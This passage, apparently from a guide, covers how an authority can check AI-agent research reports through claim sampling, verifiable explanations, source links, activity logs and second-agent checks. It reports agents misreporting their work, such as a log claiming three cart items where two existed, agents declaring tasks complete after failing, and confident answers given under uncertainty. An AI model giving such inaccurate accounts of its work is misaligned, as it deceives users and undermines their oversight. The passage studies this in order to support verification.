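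The sample has to be random because people tend to check what is easy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants reviewing an agent's answers often redid the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text, and missed errors in other parts of the work.

By checking a sample, a user also learns how far to trust the agent, which reading alone may not teach. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions. Some participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model that always argued for the right answer, and others with one that always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of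 the time. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. The study used reasoning questions rather than research reports, but a user who commissions reports for a year and checks none of them probably learns little about their accuracy.

### Claims that carry the conclusion

A random sample estimates the accuracy of the report as a whole, but the authority's decision may depend on a handful of claims. If the report makes 200 claims, a sample of 30 has only a 15% chance of including any particular one. If the decision depends on five claims, the sample will miss all five 44% of the time. The authority should therefore check every claim its decision depends on and sample the rest.

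To find them, it can cross out a claim and ask whether it would still make the same decision. Decision theory has a measure for this, the value of information, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, write as

Δ = *R* − *R*∅

where *R* is the expected result of the best decision with the information and *R*∅ the expected result of the best decision without it.

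Suppose the authority thinks the claim that "no randomised trial has been done in secondary schools" is 80% likely to be true. If it is true, commissioning a trial brings a net benefit of £100,000. If it is false, the authority wastes £200,000 repeating existing work. Without further checking, commissioning the trial is worth 0.8 × £100,000 − 0.2 × £200,000 = £40,000 on average, which is better than doing nothing. With a perfect check, the authority would commission the trial only if none existed, for an average of 0.8 × £100,000 = £80,000. The check would be worth the difference, £40,000. No check of this claim is perfect, so a longer search could be worth at most £40,000.

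By the same measure, checking the price of phone pouches is worth nothing if no plausible price would change the decision.

The four hours might then cover eight decisive claims at 15 minutes each and 30 of the other 192 at four minutes each. The authority should keep the two sets of results separate. It chose the eight deliberately, so they shouldn't be used to estimate the error rate of the rest, and an error in any one of them could overturn the conclusion even if the 30 contain no errors.

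### Explanations that allow a check

An agent can also explain how it reached a conclusion. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A busy reader may still be tempted to judge the explanation instead of opening the sources.

Their main example is a program that reports that a maze has a path to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to either trust the program or solve the maze. If the program draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check works even if the drawing doesn't reflect how the program found the path.

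Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from earlier studies to see when a person and a program together do better than either does alone. In five tasks, the explanation let people verify the program's answer, and the pair did better in all five. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and the pair did better in only three. In those three, people also gained when they saw only the program's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the studies had been published, so the table illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

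Two variations on the maze resemble the hardest sentences in the survey. In the first, the drawn path crosses a wall, so the person knows that the drawing is wrong but not whether another path exists. No one can draw the absence of a path, and the authority has the same difficulty with the sentence about trials. In the second, the program labels one of three exits as the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the path to that exit would not help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three would. "On balance, the evidence favours a ban" is also a comparison, so a reader needs to see the best studies on both sides.

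Guo and colleagues judge explanations more broadly, by how much they improve decisions. They prove that an explanation adds nothing for a perfectly rational person who already has the program's answer and all the data behind the explanation. Real people overlook things, so an explanation could help by drawing attention to a detail they missed, even if it doesn't verify the answer. This is a fair objection to the claim that explanations help only by letting people verify the answer, although the evidence for such benefits is weak. They cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which about half of the studies provided explanations, and the explanations brought no significant improvement.

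Both accounts favour links to sources over descriptions of reasoning, because a link can give the reader a document they have not seen. The reader cannot test a description of how carefully the agent weighed the evidence.

### Whether readers open the sources

A link helps verify a report only if someone opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions in March 2024. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were relevant search results for some participants and random links from other people's questions for others.

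Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. Hovering over a citation number to see the address counted as a check. Citations still raised trust in the answers. Random citations raised it less than relevant ones, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

A larger experiment did not find even that difference. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search answers to 4,927 American adults. Adding reference links increased trust by about the same amount whether the links were valid or hallucinated. Ding and colleagues' random links may have been easier to spot because their addresses often indicated an unrelated subject.

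People don't necessarily check references more when they are asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT's references, at about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5. Professionals may do little better. In a survey by *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of the 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

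An authority about to spend money has more reason to click on references than these participants, most of whom had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. But it shouldn't assume that whoever forwarded the survey had opened any of the 120 references.

### Interfaces for checking

Bansal and colleagues suggest three aids for a user deciding whether an agent achieved its goal: an overview of what the agent did, a way to drill down into its activity, and links from its output to primary sources. Researchers have since tested versions of all three.

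Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues worked with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. One study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done:

| Summary | Wrong answers that participants caught | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| A flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
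| A short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| A checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

The three designs used different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Participants' comments suggest another reason, because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps looked reasonable. An overview shows that the agent went to a sensible website, but not that it misread the price there.

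The last study compared the standard display with one that combined the checklist with links into the full record of the agent's activity. With the new display, accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, and the average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds. Based on the published averages, participants appear to have caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the standard display and 4.8 with the new one. These figures are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but they suggest that such tools shouldn't be judged by how confident their users feel.

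*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) extends linked sources with an interface that splits both the answer and the source papers into claims. It marks claims in the answer that have no support and lists claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. In a study, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edited two drafts of about 300 words written by a language model, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary source links.

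Participants' average trust in the model fell from 4.2 to 3.7 out of 7 with PaperTrail, but they did not edit the draft more. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, the averages were 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with PaperTrail. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface in about 20 minutes left them little time to edit. If so, a warning about a claim is of little use unless the reader has time to act on it.

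PaperTrail can list omissions because it compares the answer with only four papers. Magentic-UI searches the open web, and all 12 participants in its last study felt that the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

### The agent's own account of its work

A report may end by stating that the research is complete. The shopping agents in *CAVEAT* made such statements even when they had failed.

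A confident tone is little evidence that a report is correct. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model also invented facts slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall.

Agents sometimes report work they have not done. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant wanted garlic puffs and fries added to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Another task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of 12 attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed.

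An interface can make an agent's claim that it completed a requirement look confirmed. Researchers based one checklist on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as complete got a green tick.

A log that the surrounding software records is better evidence. When an agent sends a query or requests a page, the software can save the request and the response, whatever the model writes about them later. The authority can then compare the two:

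| The agent's summary | What the software's log can show |
|---|---|
| "I searched three databases" | Which databases received a query, and what they returned |
| "I read the trial in full" | Whether the agent requested the paper, and how much of its text came back |
| "I weighed all the estimates against each other" | Only whether the estimates reached the model, not what it did with them |

Singha Roy and colleagues counted how many of the links in a report the agent had opened. Across their sets of questions, Sol, an OpenAI model, had opened 16% to 30% of the links, and Luna, another OpenAI model, had opened 9% to 19%. Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 1.1% to 3.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had opened 0.2% to 2.3%. These agents cited mostly from what the search results showed them. At the highest rate for Opus 5.5, an agent would have opened about three of the authority's 120 references.

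Some agents leave almost every link unopened, so an unopened link is a poor sign that a source was invented. It does mean the agent may have seen only an excerpt, which gives the authority a good reason to read the paper behind a decisive claim. An opened link doesn't prove careful reading either. QUEST, another agent in the study, often opened pages but received only extracts, which a filter had chosen to match what the agent was looking for.

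Reading the log correctly takes some knowledge of the software. With OpenAI's search tool, counting only the recorded page-opening actions would have missed about three-quarters of the pages opened, because those pages appeared inside the results of other calls. Google's research agent returned only the report and its links through its API, so Singha Roy and colleagues could not measure that agent. An authority that expects to check reports this way should find out what a product records before buying it.

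### When a second agent helps

A second agent could check all 200 claims and leave the authority to look at the ones it flags. This works best when each check is narrow and the checker has the evidence in front of it. Under those conditions, the systems in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* caught most of their own overstated claims about related papers. Many such errors are visible within the answer. In a larger set of wrong claims, 58% to 90%, depending on the system, came with an acknowledgment that the question was still open. A checker can notice that conflict without new research, even if it is the model that wrote the answer.

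The second agent can find only the errors that are detectable from what it reads. Hirsch and colleagues told their human annotators not to open any web pages, and to compare the report only with the plan, notes and list of sources that the other agents had passed to its writer. This suited their purpose, which was to find where errors entered. But if an agent had misread a trial and the writer had copied its note accurately, the annotators would not have caught the error. The authority's second agent should therefore get the original sources, not the first agent's notes.

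Shared sources can also cause a checker that reasons well to fail, as the misleading tool messages did in Jeffries's archive study. People are vulnerable too. The DeepFact specialists did not correct the errors they shared with the checking agent.

The effect is largest for omissions. Suppose a trial exists and each of two agents has a 30% chance of missing it. If their failures are independent, both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose they use the same search engine, which has a 20% chance of not covering the trial. If it does cover the trial, each agent independently overlooks it 12.5% of the time. Each agent's overall chance of missing the trial is still 30%, but the chance that both do is

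0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 21%

and no number of extra agents with the same search engine can bring it below 20%.

If the authority started out thinking there was a 50% chance that a trial existed, one empty search would lower that to 23%. A second empty search would lower it to 8% if the agents were independent, but only to about 18% if they used the same search engine.

Shared training may have a similar effect. Two models trained on the same web pages could both draw on the same outdated review. Switching to another company's model may reduce this problem but is unlikely to remove it, since developers train on much of the same public text. Using a different search engine at least changes which documents the second agent can find.

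To check the sentence about trials, the authority should ask a second agent, from a different product, to find a randomised trial in secondary schools, without showing it the first report. If the agent names a trial, a person can open the paper and see in a few minutes whether schools, classes or pupils were assigned at random. If the authority asked only whether the sentence is correct, the agent could answer yes or no, which would be hard to check.
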